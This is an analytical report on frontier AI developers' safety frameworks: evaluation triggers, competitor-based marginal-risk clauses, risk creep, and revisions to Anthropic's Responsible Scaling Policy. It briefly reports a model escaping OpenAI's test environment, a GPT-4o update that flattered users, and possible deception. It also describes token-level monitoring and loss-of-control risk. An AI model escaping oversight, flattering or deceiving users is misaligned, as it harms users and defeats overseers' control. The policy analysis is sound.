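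### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Full evaluations are slow and need scarce experts, so developers first decide which versions to evaluate. From October 2024 until the rewrite in 2026, Anthropic had an unusually explicit rule that it would comprehensively assess any model that was "notably more capable" than the last one it had assessed this way. A model qualified if its effective compute, judged by automated tests in risk-relevant areas, had risen at least fourfold, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.

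Effective compute combines the computation that goes into training a model with improvements in how developers use it. Roughly, it is the computation they would have needed to get the same performance with the old methods. The change from one model to the next is

$$\frac{E_2}{E_1} = \frac{C_2}{C_1} \times a$$

where $C$ is the actual computation and $a$ is how many times more efficient the new methods are. If a developer doubles the computation and its new methods need only half as much for the same result, effective compute rises by 2 × 2 = 4. The model then meets the condition, although the developer has only doubled the computation.

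Nobody can measure $a$ directly. But developers know from earlier models how test results improve with more computation, so they can estimate how much computation the old methods would have needed to produce the new results. The estimate depends on the tests, because a model can improve much more in one subject than in another.

The rule also needs a starting point for measuring increases in effective compute. Suppose Anthropic releases a series of models, each with 2.5 times the effective compute of the one before. Each increase is less than fourfold, but two in a row multiply effective compute by 6.25.

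| Release | Rise since previous release | Rise since last full assessment | Full assessment under the rule? | Total rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | no | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 6.25 | yes | 6.25 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | no | 15.6 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 6.25 | yes | 39.1 |

Anthropic measured the increase in effective compute from the last fully assessed model, so every second release in the example gets a full assessment. If each model were compared only with the previous release, none of them would get one, even though the fourth has 39 times the effective compute of the model that started the series. If each release had only 1.2 times the effective compute of the one before, the eighth would be the first to require a full assessment. Whatever the size of the steps, a model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one assessed gets a full assessment before release.

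The starting point still moves, because each full assessment resets it. This is mostly harmless as long as assessors check whether the model has reached a fixed capability threshold, since the comparison with an earlier model then only determines when a full assessment is due. If they checked only whether the new model was much more dangerous than the last one they assessed, small increases could again add up unnoticed from one assessment to the next.

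The six-month condition covered progress that compute estimates measure poorly. Developers keep improving a finished model by training it on new examples, giving it tools and finding better ways to prompt it. Anthropic had no good measure of how much these changes added, so it used elapsed time instead. The starting point also matters here, because a company that releases a model every two months would never reach six months if each release restarted the count.

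Anthropic used the exemption in August 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.1 less than three months after Claude Opus 4. It issued an addendum to Opus 4's system card, the report that developers publish on a model's tests and risks, instead of a new card. It reasoned that Opus 4.1 met neither condition when compared with Opus 4, but it ran some of the safety tests anyway.

### Rules without a number

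Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)* requires the company to publish a discussion if a new model is "significantly more capable" than those in its last Risk Report, a periodic assessment of its models. The discussion must explain how the new abilities affect the earlier risk analysis. New models are now compared with those in the last report, so several small improvements between reports still add up. But the policy no longer uses the fourfold figure to define a significant improvement, so outsiders will find it harder to show that Anthropic failed to publish a required discussion.

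The case for dropping the number was that four times the effective compute could make a model much better at biology but hardly any better at hacking, and a new tool could make a model much more dangerous with no extra training. A judgement about actual abilities can take this into account, but it leaves more to the discretion of the people judging, who work for a company that wants to release the model.

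Google is precise about where to count from and leaves the amount open. It fully assesses a new frontier model before the first external release. For later versions it asks two questions:

- Does the version have meaningful new capabilities, or perform materially better, than the last version that went through a full assessment?
- Could the improvement materially undermine the reasons for considering the model's risk acceptable?

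Google requires a new assessment only if both answers are yes. A version that is much better at translation might therefore not need one. To answer the questions, staff look at the model's origin, its size, the kinds of input it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. They may also run a light version of the tests for dangerous abilities.

Google compares each new version with the last fully assessed one, so a series of small gains shows up as one large gain. The weak point is the general benchmarks, because an update can make a model better at one dangerous task without changing its average score. Staff would then see no reason in those scores to look more closely.

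Google also sets alert thresholds a little below its critical levels, in case a model reaches a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress becomes so fast that this safety buffer is too small, Google may test more often or adjust the alerts. It may also update an alert threshold when a model reaches it but turns out to be far from the critical level. That is a reasonable response to a false alarm, but repeated updates would raise the alert threshold as models improved while the critical level stayed the same, so warnings would come later and later.

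OpenAI's framework is based on the danger a release could pose rather than on how it differs from the previous version. It applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards already covers the risks. Its examples are every frontier model the company plans to release, AI agents that substantially extend what its systems can do, and incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains. It also covers significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or releasing its weights, which a rule based only on the model itself would miss.

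OpenAI does not say which baseline it uses to measure the gain from an incremental update. If staff compare each update with the previous one, ten small gains may add up without any of them being "unexpectedly significant". The general condition should eventually apply, since a model close to a threshold has a plausible chance of crossing it however it got there. But somebody has to know that the model is close, which requires a recent test.

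OpenAI also has two levels of testing. It runs automated evaluations on every model the framework covers, and sets in advance the scores that indicate a model may have crossed a threshold. If the company's Safety Advisory Group asks for more, OpenAI adds slower tests, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model. OpenAI says it now releases models more often and needs tests that can keep up. It plans periodic deeper studies to check that the automated tests are still reliable.

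OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use it. An old model can therefore become more dangerous without a new release. The company says it monitors these techniques and reassesses its evaluations as needed, whereas Anthropic's six-month condition would have required a reassessment at a set time.

More recently, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) described a different trigger for safety reviews. A model needs a review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before external release, regardless of how much it has changed. This helps less with updates after release, because the model has no further stage to enter.

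### Changes in behaviour

Most of these triggers depend on a model becoming more capable, but a model can become worse without gaining capabilities. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, nine days after publishing version 2 of its framework. The framework covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Making the model more agreeable gave no reason to expect a jump in its ability to cause such harm, and none of the framework's triggers would have required a full evaluation.

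Google's questions about new versions have the same limitation, but the stealth level partly makes up for it. Once a model reaches that level, Google periodically assesses the remaining risk, and these assessments may cover the model's tendencies as well as its abilities. The next assessment could therefore reveal that an update had made a model more inclined to deceive people, even if it was no more capable.

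### Relying on the previous model's record

Developers often use a new model's predecessors as evidence when they assess it. Anthropic argues in its August 2026 report that its models are very unlikely to have undetected severe, pervasive misalignment, meaning harmful aims of their own that affect their behaviour across most situations. One of its four supporting claims is that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes this unlikely. The others draw on experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, how Anthropic trained the new models, and direct tests of their alignment.

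A good record is useful evidence, but weaker than it looks. Even if one new model in ten had a hidden problem of this kind, a run of ten without one would not be surprising. A record also includes only the problems that people found, so an unnoticed problem in an old model would count in favour of the new one. Anthropic also lists as a limitation of its argument that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. If they do, the previous model would be least useful for predicting the next one when the difference between them matters most. The other three claims are therefore important, especially the direct tests, which don't assume that the new model resembles the old one.

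OpenAI relies on earlier results more routinely. If it fine-tunes or compresses a model it has already found to be below the High level, or trains a smaller model to imitate it, the new model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. This is sensible for a single step, since a compressed copy rarely does more than the original. The wording is less clear about a series of changes. If OpenAI tests model A, fine-tunes it into B without a new test and then fine-tunes B into C, a reviewer could treat C as a small change to B or as a larger change to A, the only one of the three that was tested.

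Developers sometimes compare a release with the most advanced models instead of with its predecessor. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, and a spokesperson explained that it was not a frontier model. That may be a fair way to allocate scarce testing time. But because the most advanced models keep improving, a model that would have merited a full report one year can, with the same abilities, be released without one the next.

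The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed what can happen when a company misjudges a model's abilities. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped from its test environment. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* names this incident and the early evidence about Astra as the two developments that underscored the growing risks.

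OpenAI now requires closer monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning on a model at least as capable as Sol, one of its earlier models. The monitoring samples every token, a small piece of text that the model processes, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This adds about 20 percent to the computation. Because the comparison is always with Sol, a later model that meets the threshold needs the monitoring even if it is barely better than the one before it.

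## Does comparing with competitors' models let total risk creep upward?

Comparing with competitors' models can let total risk creep upward, and several companies' safety policies make this possible. If a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, a developer can argue that its own model adds little risk and that strong safeguards on it would achieve little. Each developer may be right about its own release, but every release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so total risk can keep rising even though each release adds little.

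### What the clauses allow

In April 2025 OpenAI added a section on marginal risk to its *Preparedness Framework*. It applies when another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and doesn't protect it comparably. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, on four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the situation has occurred.
- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
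- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause within days of its publication.

Anthropic's clause was originally much narrower. As Williams and colleagues recount, the company's 2023 policy mentioned loosening its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government for regulation.

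Anthropic replaced this arrangement in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to have whatever its competitors do, and separately recommends stricter ones for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to adopt alone. Anthropic may conclude that the industry's absolute risk is high and still go ahead, partly because other companies' models pose risks anyway. It must then publish how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

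Meta considers other models at an earlier stage, when it decides how dangerous its own model is. A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. Taken literally, this means that if two developers each had a model that could give an attacker everything he needs, both could conclude that their model is below the threshold, because neither model uniquely enables the attack. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

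Courts have faced the same problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends his career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to make him ill. Each mine can argue that he would have fallen ill even without his exposure there. Some courts would still hold all five liable.

| Developer | What a competitor's model can affect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | the safeguards it requires | in the 2025 framework, which OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting |
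| Anthropic, 2024 to early 2026 | the safeguards it requires | replaced in February 2026 |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | the decision to go ahead | in version 3.4, of July 2026 |
| Google, general clause | whether it adopts its own protocols | removed in September 2025 |
| Google, security clause | how well it protects a model's weights | kept in September 2025; the April 2026 version still considers comparable public models |
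| Meta | whether a model counts as critical | in its policy as of October 2025 |
| Microsoft | how much uplift a model provides beyond current tools, including open-weight models | in its policy as of October 2025 |
| Amazon | how much uplift a model provides beyond public research and existing tools, which may include other models | in its policy as of October 2025 |

### How every release can look safe

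*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns about a shift towards post-AI baselines, which count existing AI models as part of the background. Each new model may then seem to add little risk, even as their combined risk becomes unacceptable.

Suppose 10 in 1,000 attempts at some dangerous task succeed with 2023 technology. Three companies take turns releasing models, and each new model adds 4 successes to what the best available model allows. Each company permits itself up to 5 extra successes per release. After six releases, all of them have kept to their limit, but successes have risen from 10 to 34. If they had agreed on a limit of 15 above the 2023 level, the fourth release would have exceeded it.

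Each company has released two models and added 8 successes, so even a company that kept an honest running total of its own contributions would see only a third of the increase. The companies can also stay within a per-release limit by taking smaller steps more often, and those steps add up faster when there are more companies.

The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "risk creep" for what happens when many models each add a little risk and the additions compound, even though no single model crosses a threshold for a new danger. It also notes that an irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model. This admission is notable because the Forum represents the companies whose policies contain the clauses on comparison with competitors' models.

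The Forum still has reservations about fixed baselines, which it calls static historical standards. As noted above, it objects that they ignore changing threats and can hold back a careful developer. It also thinks companies may be unable to keep to them without industry-wide standards.

These are better reasons for flexibility in deciding what to do than for moving the baseline a company measures risk from. If vaccines improve, for example, a reviewer can record that the same model has become less dangerous and still measure its risk against a 2023 baseline. Anthropic's current policy already separates measuring risk from deciding what to do. For novel biological and chemical weapons, its example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The company can consider competitors' current models later, when it decides whether to go ahead.

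As a possible compromise, the Forum suggests that developers commit to standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information for others to check. This would stop one company from falling below the rest, but they could still all lower their standards together. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* instead asks developers to state which baseline they use, be more open about risk factors, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. That would require someone to estimate total risk, which no company can easily do from its own records.

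### What a developer would have to establish

According to Williams and colleagues, before a company lowers a safeguard because of a competitor, it must correctly judge that the competitor's model has crossed the capability threshold, that the model lacks equivalent safeguards, and that lowering the company's own safeguard would not meaningfully increase total risk.

Companies find it hard to tell whether even their own models have crossed a threshold. For a competitor's model, they may have to rely on press releases and model cards, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. A company that overestimates the competitor's model will wrongly think it is allowed to relax its own safeguards.

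Safeguards are even harder to compare. Competitors keep some of them secret, and an outsider who only observes a model's answers may miss precautions taken before release. Two companies can also achieve the same protection by different methods. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of judging how well their own safeguards work. Joint testing, which OpenAI and Anthropic have tried, could help.

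The last judgment requires a definition of a "meaningful" increase, and none of the policies gives a number. If a company has an independent 80 percent chance of being right about each of the three judgments, it will be right about all of them only 51 percent of the time. Commercial pressure also makes the company more likely to wrongly decide that its competitor is dangerous and careless, because that decision saves it money.

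### When one more unprotected model adds risk

Even with perfect information, a company can lower its safeguards without raising the risk of misuse only under certain conditions. Williams and colleagues name three, for models of equal capability:

- **Awareness:** people with bad intentions already know that the competitor's model will help them.
- **Low switching costs:** they can move to it easily. Someone used to a chatbot may struggle to run an open-weight model on his own hardware.
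- **No complementarities:** they gain nothing by using both models together. This fails if, say, one is better at planning an attack and the other at solving technical problems along the way.

They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

The first two can be put into numbers. Suppose 100 people try to misuse a well-protected model, which refuses them all, and a share $s$ of them then gets the same help from a competitor. The safeguard stops

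$$100 \times (1-s)$$

people. If 90 of them switch, it still stops 10, and removing it would let those 10 through. It is useless only if everyone switches.

Accidents depend less on what other models are available. If weak safeguards lead a chatbot to give seriously harmful health advice to 1 in 100,000 users, a competitor with a million users harms 10 people. A company with 100 million users that copies those safeguards harms another 1,000. These users weren't looking for bad advice, so the availability of a worse chatbot elsewhere makes no difference to them.

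For loss of control, where AI systems escape human oversight, Williams and colleagues suggest that if one risky model carries a 1 percent chance of such an event, two could double it. With independent risks this is nearly right:

$$1 - 0.99^2 = 0.0199$$

or 1.99 percent. Ten such models would bring the total to 9.6 percent.

Independence is a strong assumption because developers use similar methods. If both models would fail for the same reason and at the same time, the total risk stays at 1 percent. If half of each model's risk comes from a shared flaw, the total is about 1.5 percent. But escaped models might exchange code or reinforce each other's harmful behaviour, which could push the total above 2 percent.

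If the risks are independent and each developer's is $p$, the last of $n$ developers adds

$$p(1-p)^{n-1}$$

When $p$ is 1 percent, the second developer adds 0.99 percentage points of risk and the tenth still adds 0.91, so the presence of other developers hardly excuses either one. When $p$ is 80 percent, the third developer adds only 3.2 points, as in the earlier example. Counting only marginal risk therefore reduces a developer's apparent risk the most when total risk is highest.

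### Sudden and gradual erosion

Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which these comparisons could weaken safety standards. In a race to the bottom, one developer abandons its safeguards and others quickly follow, so the least responsible company sets the standard. In gradual erosion, many companies make small cuts to their safeguards that each look justified, and nobody notices the total.

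OpenAI's conditions offer some protection against both. Because the company must stay more protective than its competitor, two companies with the same rule and accurate information could not keep undercutting each other. But both could still weaken their safeguards a lot in one step. If each blocks 95 percent of harmful requests and a third developer releases an equally capable model that blocks 50 percent, the rule would allow them to drop to 51 percent. The only condition that could prevent this is that each company must first judge that total risk would not meaningfully increase. OpenAI has also promised to announce such a change publicly.

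Safeguards can begin to erode gradually even if no company defects, because companies may misjudge each other. Suppose two companies each block 95 percent, but each sees only part of the other's safeguards and underestimates them by 3 points. Each is willing to stay just 1 point above its estimate of the other and considers a drop of up to 4 points too small to matter.

The first company estimates that the second blocks 92 percent of harmful requests, and lowers its own rate to 93. The second estimates the first at 90 and drops to 91. The first then drops to 89. After ten moves, the company that moved last blocks only 75 percent, and the share it lets through has risen from 5 to 25 percent. Each company has believed throughout that it was the more careful one. With accurate estimates, neither would have moved, which makes OpenAI's promise to share information more important than it may seem.

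Nobody has yet shown that these comparisons are increasing total risk. Williams and colleagues argue from the wording of the policies and report no case in which a company lowered its safeguards under such a clause. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, had not yet arisen. But the clauses spread quickly. The first policies from OpenAI and Google had no such clause, and the one in Anthropic's first policy covered only emergencies. By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors, explicitly or implicitly.

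### Should competitors matter at all?

A safeguard that changes no outcome uses resources without any benefit. If everyone a filter refuses can immediately get the same help elsewhere, the filter prevents no attacks, but it still takes staff time and money and may turn away biologists with legitimate questions. A company that moved those resources to a safeguard that works would make people safer, even though its written policy might look weaker.

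Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concludes that a promise to hold back regardless of what competitors do could leave the world less safe. GovAI also thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow in practice. But it worries that others will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

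This argument is much stronger against a long pause than against keeping a particular safeguard. Companies have recently accepted some delay without waiting for competitors to do the same. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen safety and security, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so a six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. OpenAI has also paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra until it could meet its own standards. These cases show that companies can accept some delay for the sake of caution despite competition, though not that they could wait for years.

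This reasoning also causes a problem when every company uses it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, which includes the company's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Only one developer can be first, but if several believe that the world is safer with them in front, each has a reason not to slow down.

Some critics reject marginal risk altogether. They compare AI developers to a laboratory with security so poor that it has a 1 percent chance of starting a pandemic every month. A second laboratory that is just as careless doesn't make the first one's conduct acceptable. Williams and colleagues note that biologists do sometimes consider marginal risk, since one more laboratory may add relatively little risk if several already work with a virus. But those laboratories work under strict regulation, unlike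 frontier AI developers.

The critics also object that marginal risk makes cooperation harder, because developers who use it treat other companies' recklessness as fixed when they could be trying to agree on limits. A developer that lowers its safeguards also changes the baseline for everyone else. If its own reduction adds 1 unit of risk and five competitors respond with reductions that add 1 each, the decision has added 6 units, but the developer's calculation includes only the first.

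Defenders reply that many people at these companies build frontier AI because they believe they are improving the chances of a good outcome, not merely because they think they add little to the harm. That may be true, but a company can make that case without first discounting the risk. Anthropic's current policy goes some way towards this by requiring the company to acknowledge significant absolute risk even where its marginal contribution is limited.

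Another reply is that when a project is so dangerous that its own developer would rather not run the risk, every developer may prefer to hold back as long as the others do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to the plan. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by breaking the agreement whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, conditional promises to hold back can be enough, provided each side can see that the others are keeping theirs.

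Anthropic has made promises of this kind. For models that could automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it, Anthropic will delay development as needed to match its competitors' overall protection if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment doesn't apply if even one of these competitors can't make that case. Anthropic will also delay if it has a significant lead and cannot yet make such a case itself, and it says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations.

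OpenAI has proposed a common rule instead, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, so that careful companies aren't at a commercial disadvantage. If every leading developer accepted such a rule and outsiders could verify compliance, a company would have much less reason to lower its safeguards to match a competitor's.

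## How can a revised safety policy be told from an eroded one?

A company can amend its safety framework one clause at a time, so the policy can drift. The company has revised the policy if the amendments follow from better evidence and the policy still protects people about as well, but has eroded it if they mainly make it easier to satisfy. The wording rarely shows which has happened, because a careful company and a hurried one may delete the same sentence. It helps to know what reason the company gave, when it gave it, and how its models fare under both the old rule and the new one.

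### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is a good case study because the company keeps the old versions online and gives reasons for most changes. Anthropic published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. The first stayed in force for 13 months, while the last five appeared within five months.

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, an early account of the policy, presents the commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable feature. Anthropic would stop scaling up its models, or delay releasing them, whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. It was adopting these rules "unilaterally".

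After a year, Anthropic checked how well it had kept to the policy and reported four small lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. In one subject, it had not designed its tests to establish the required safety buffer of a sixfold increase in effective compute.

In October 2024 the company relaxed both rules. It extended the interval to six months because the shorter deadline had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over good ones. It replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates because nobody could yet measure such a buffer reliably. It also added a threshold for AI that significantly advances AI research.

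In March 2025 Anthropic split that threshold in two and added one for weapons development by states. In May, the same month it put ASL-3 into effect, it narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The list had previously left out only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but now it left out all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a few employees with the skill to steal one would hardly affect that danger.

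The February 2026 rewrite dropped the promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Four more versions had followed by July, mostly changing definitions and oversight.

| Commitment | First text | Changes | Version 3.4 (July 2026) | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | 2023: pause or delay whenever safeguards fall behind | February 2026: unconditional promise dropped | promises delay only in certain competitive situations; would "strongly consider" it in others | a lone pause could let the least careful developers set the pace |
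| Timing of assessments | 2023: every three months | 2024: after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of other improvements; February 2026: fourfold rule dropped | a Risk Report every three to six months, plus an analysis of any significantly more capable model | in 2024: frequent deadlines crowded out better testing |
| AI research | 2024: AI that can significantly advance AI development | March 2025: split into automating entry-level research and dramatically accelerating progress; February 2026: lower level dropped; April and July 2026: definition reworded | AI could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, which is hard to define |
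| Novel weapons | March 2025: substantial help for moderately resourced state programmes | February 2026: significant help for expert-backed teams; May 2026: replacement of scarce experts | AI could do what would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists | the new wording better tracks the threat of concern |

### What each comparison reveals

Comparing each version with the previous one shows exactly which words changed, while people still remember why. It is the best way to check whether an amendment is as minor as claimed. In July 2026 Anthropic's website offered marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. It listed none for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, although 3.0 changed the most. Readers could still learn that version 3.0 had dropped the pledge to pause, because newspapers reported it at once.

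Other losses are visible only when a policy is compared with its first version. Anthropic originally promised to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. It dropped this promise in March 2025, on the grounds that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups, and eleven months later it stopped defining future levels altogether. Compared with the previous version, this last change removed only levels that were mostly blank, because the company had already dropped its promise to fill them in.

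Compared with its first version, the policy now depends much more on Anthropic's own judgment. The first version relied on tests specified in advance. From October 2024 the company instead had to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold, because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Since February 2026 Anthropic has been expected to make a "strong argument" that a risk is under control, because it found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid. Both reasons are plausible, but nobody can check the strength of an argument against a calendar, as an outsider could with the 2023 rules. That kind of check is how Anthropic knew it was three days late.

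A comparison with the first version also shows what the policy has gained. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, must seek outside review in some circumstances, and has given its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request one. With two to four reports a year, it assesses its models about as often as it planned to in 2023, though it need not produce a report before releasing a model.

But the first version was sometimes wrong. In 2023, Anthropic treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for stricter safeguards. A year later, it concluded that this ability, at the threshold it had set, did not require stricter safeguards, and made it a trigger for further tests instead. A reviewer who counted every departure from the 2023 policy as erosion would mistake this correction for erosion too.

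Comparing Google's framework with its previous version can give a different result from comparing it with the first. In September 2025, Google removed its general clause about competitors but kept the one about security. This made the framework stricter on this point than the previous version, but still looser than the first, which had no such clause. In April 2026, Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which made the framework stricter in another respect than any earlier version.

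### Scoring policies against a common standard

A reviewer can also measure policies against a standard that no developer wrote. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each company and criterion, it gives a score, quotations from the framework, the reasoning behind the score and a suggested improvement.

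Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best score among the 12 companies on each criterion would reach 51 percent, so much of the shortfall comes from not adopting practices that at least one competitor already has.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best practice found on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
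| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding possible dangers | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: setting limits and measuring against them | 17% | 28% |

Even the best practices score low on analysis, which matters most for detecting erosion. Every company scored below 25 percent on saying how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, so a company can change what it considers acceptable without editing the document. If it had instead said it would accept, for example, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a given disaster per year, a later change to 1 in 1,000 would be obvious.

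Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. They complain that outsiders can't easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening without a change log and reasons, though they don't claim that every such change was wrong.

The researchers acknowledge that the scores assess what companies have written, which may differ from what they do, and measure whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is. They also acknowledge that scoring involves judgment. A single total can also hide erosion. If a company gains 10 points on governance and loses 10 on safeguards, and both count equally, its total stays the same.

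The study came out before Anthropic's rewrite, so the 34 percent figure applies to an earlier version. Scoring all nine versions on the same 65 criteria would show whether the policy has become stronger or weaker by that standard, and in which areas.

### The case for changing the rules

When Anthropic wrote its first policy, language models were essentially chat programs. By 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks. Anthropic says it deliberately left the later safety levels mostly undefined until it knew more about the models they would apply to.

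Quick tests no longer settled how dangerous Anthropic's models were in biology, so the company supported a long laboratory trial. The results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models become available before such a study ends.

A single company may also be unable to provide some of the stronger protections. The research organisation RAND describes its SL5 standard, which aims to keep a model's weights safe from the most capable attackers, as "currently not possible", and says that meeting it will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic chose to admit this difficulty. It could instead have defined its higher levels so loosely that it would easily meet them, and nobody would then have reported a broken promise.

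Anthropic's other reason is that a rule nobody else follows may do little good, since competitors can carry on during a pause. Its own experience partly contradicts this, because it credits the original policy with making its staff build stronger safeguards and encouraging competitors to adopt similar frameworks. A commitment one company makes alone can therefore change what others do, though copying a document is much easier for a competitor than joining a pause.

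### Thresholds that move as models approach

Critics reply that a policy is supposed to bind a company even when it becomes hard to keep. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that Anthropic broke promises on which people had based important decisions. He sees the old safety levels as a way for the company to bind itself. If it can rewrite the policy at any time and judges its own arguments, outsiders have to trust it. A commenter on LessWrong adds that if the original commitment had depended on other companies making similar ones, the policy could have said so. *Responsible Capability Scaling* supports the commenter, since it describes the rules as unilateral.

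TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports that observers fear that, without clear thresholds, risk could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

The more specific charge is that Anthropic redrew thresholds just as its models came close to them. On 10 February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower AI research threshold, but admitted that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had reached it. Version 3.0 of its policy, released two weeks later, dropped that threshold. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful aims. That duty partly survives, because Risk Reports now cover the subject.

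Anthropic then reworded the remaining threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, twice. Its definition of doubling is demanding. If effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one:

$$9 \times 9 = 81$$

In April Anthropic specified that the threshold refers to the pace of AI progress overall rather than the productivity of its researchers. In July it clarified that progress twice as fast as it would have been without AI does not necessarily meet the threshold. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the pace to 60 percent of its earlier level, but AI doubles that to 120 percent. Progress is then only a fifth faster than before, so the threshold is not met. Anthropic reasons that in such cases the trend may continue instead of accelerating.

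The July wording took effect on the 8th. METR, an independent research organisation, later used non-public data to review Anthropic's assessment of the models Anthropic had on the 15th. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

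Anthropic changed its novel-weapons threshold in May. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold had covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The August Risk Report acknowledges that Anthropic's models may give such people significant help, but finds that they don't meet the new threshold. The revision also made the rule stricter in one respect, by including weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19. The February version had applied only to weapons that could do far more damage than that.

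Suspicious timing can have an innocent explanation, since companies tend to discover that a definition is ambiguous when they have to apply it to a real model. Anthropic also did not move the doubling threshold out of reach, since it declared in November that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that in a system card dated only a day earlier, Anthropic did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the declaration was based on the progress Anthropic expected, not on any current model. The critics' charge therefore fits the weapons threshold better than the doubling threshold.

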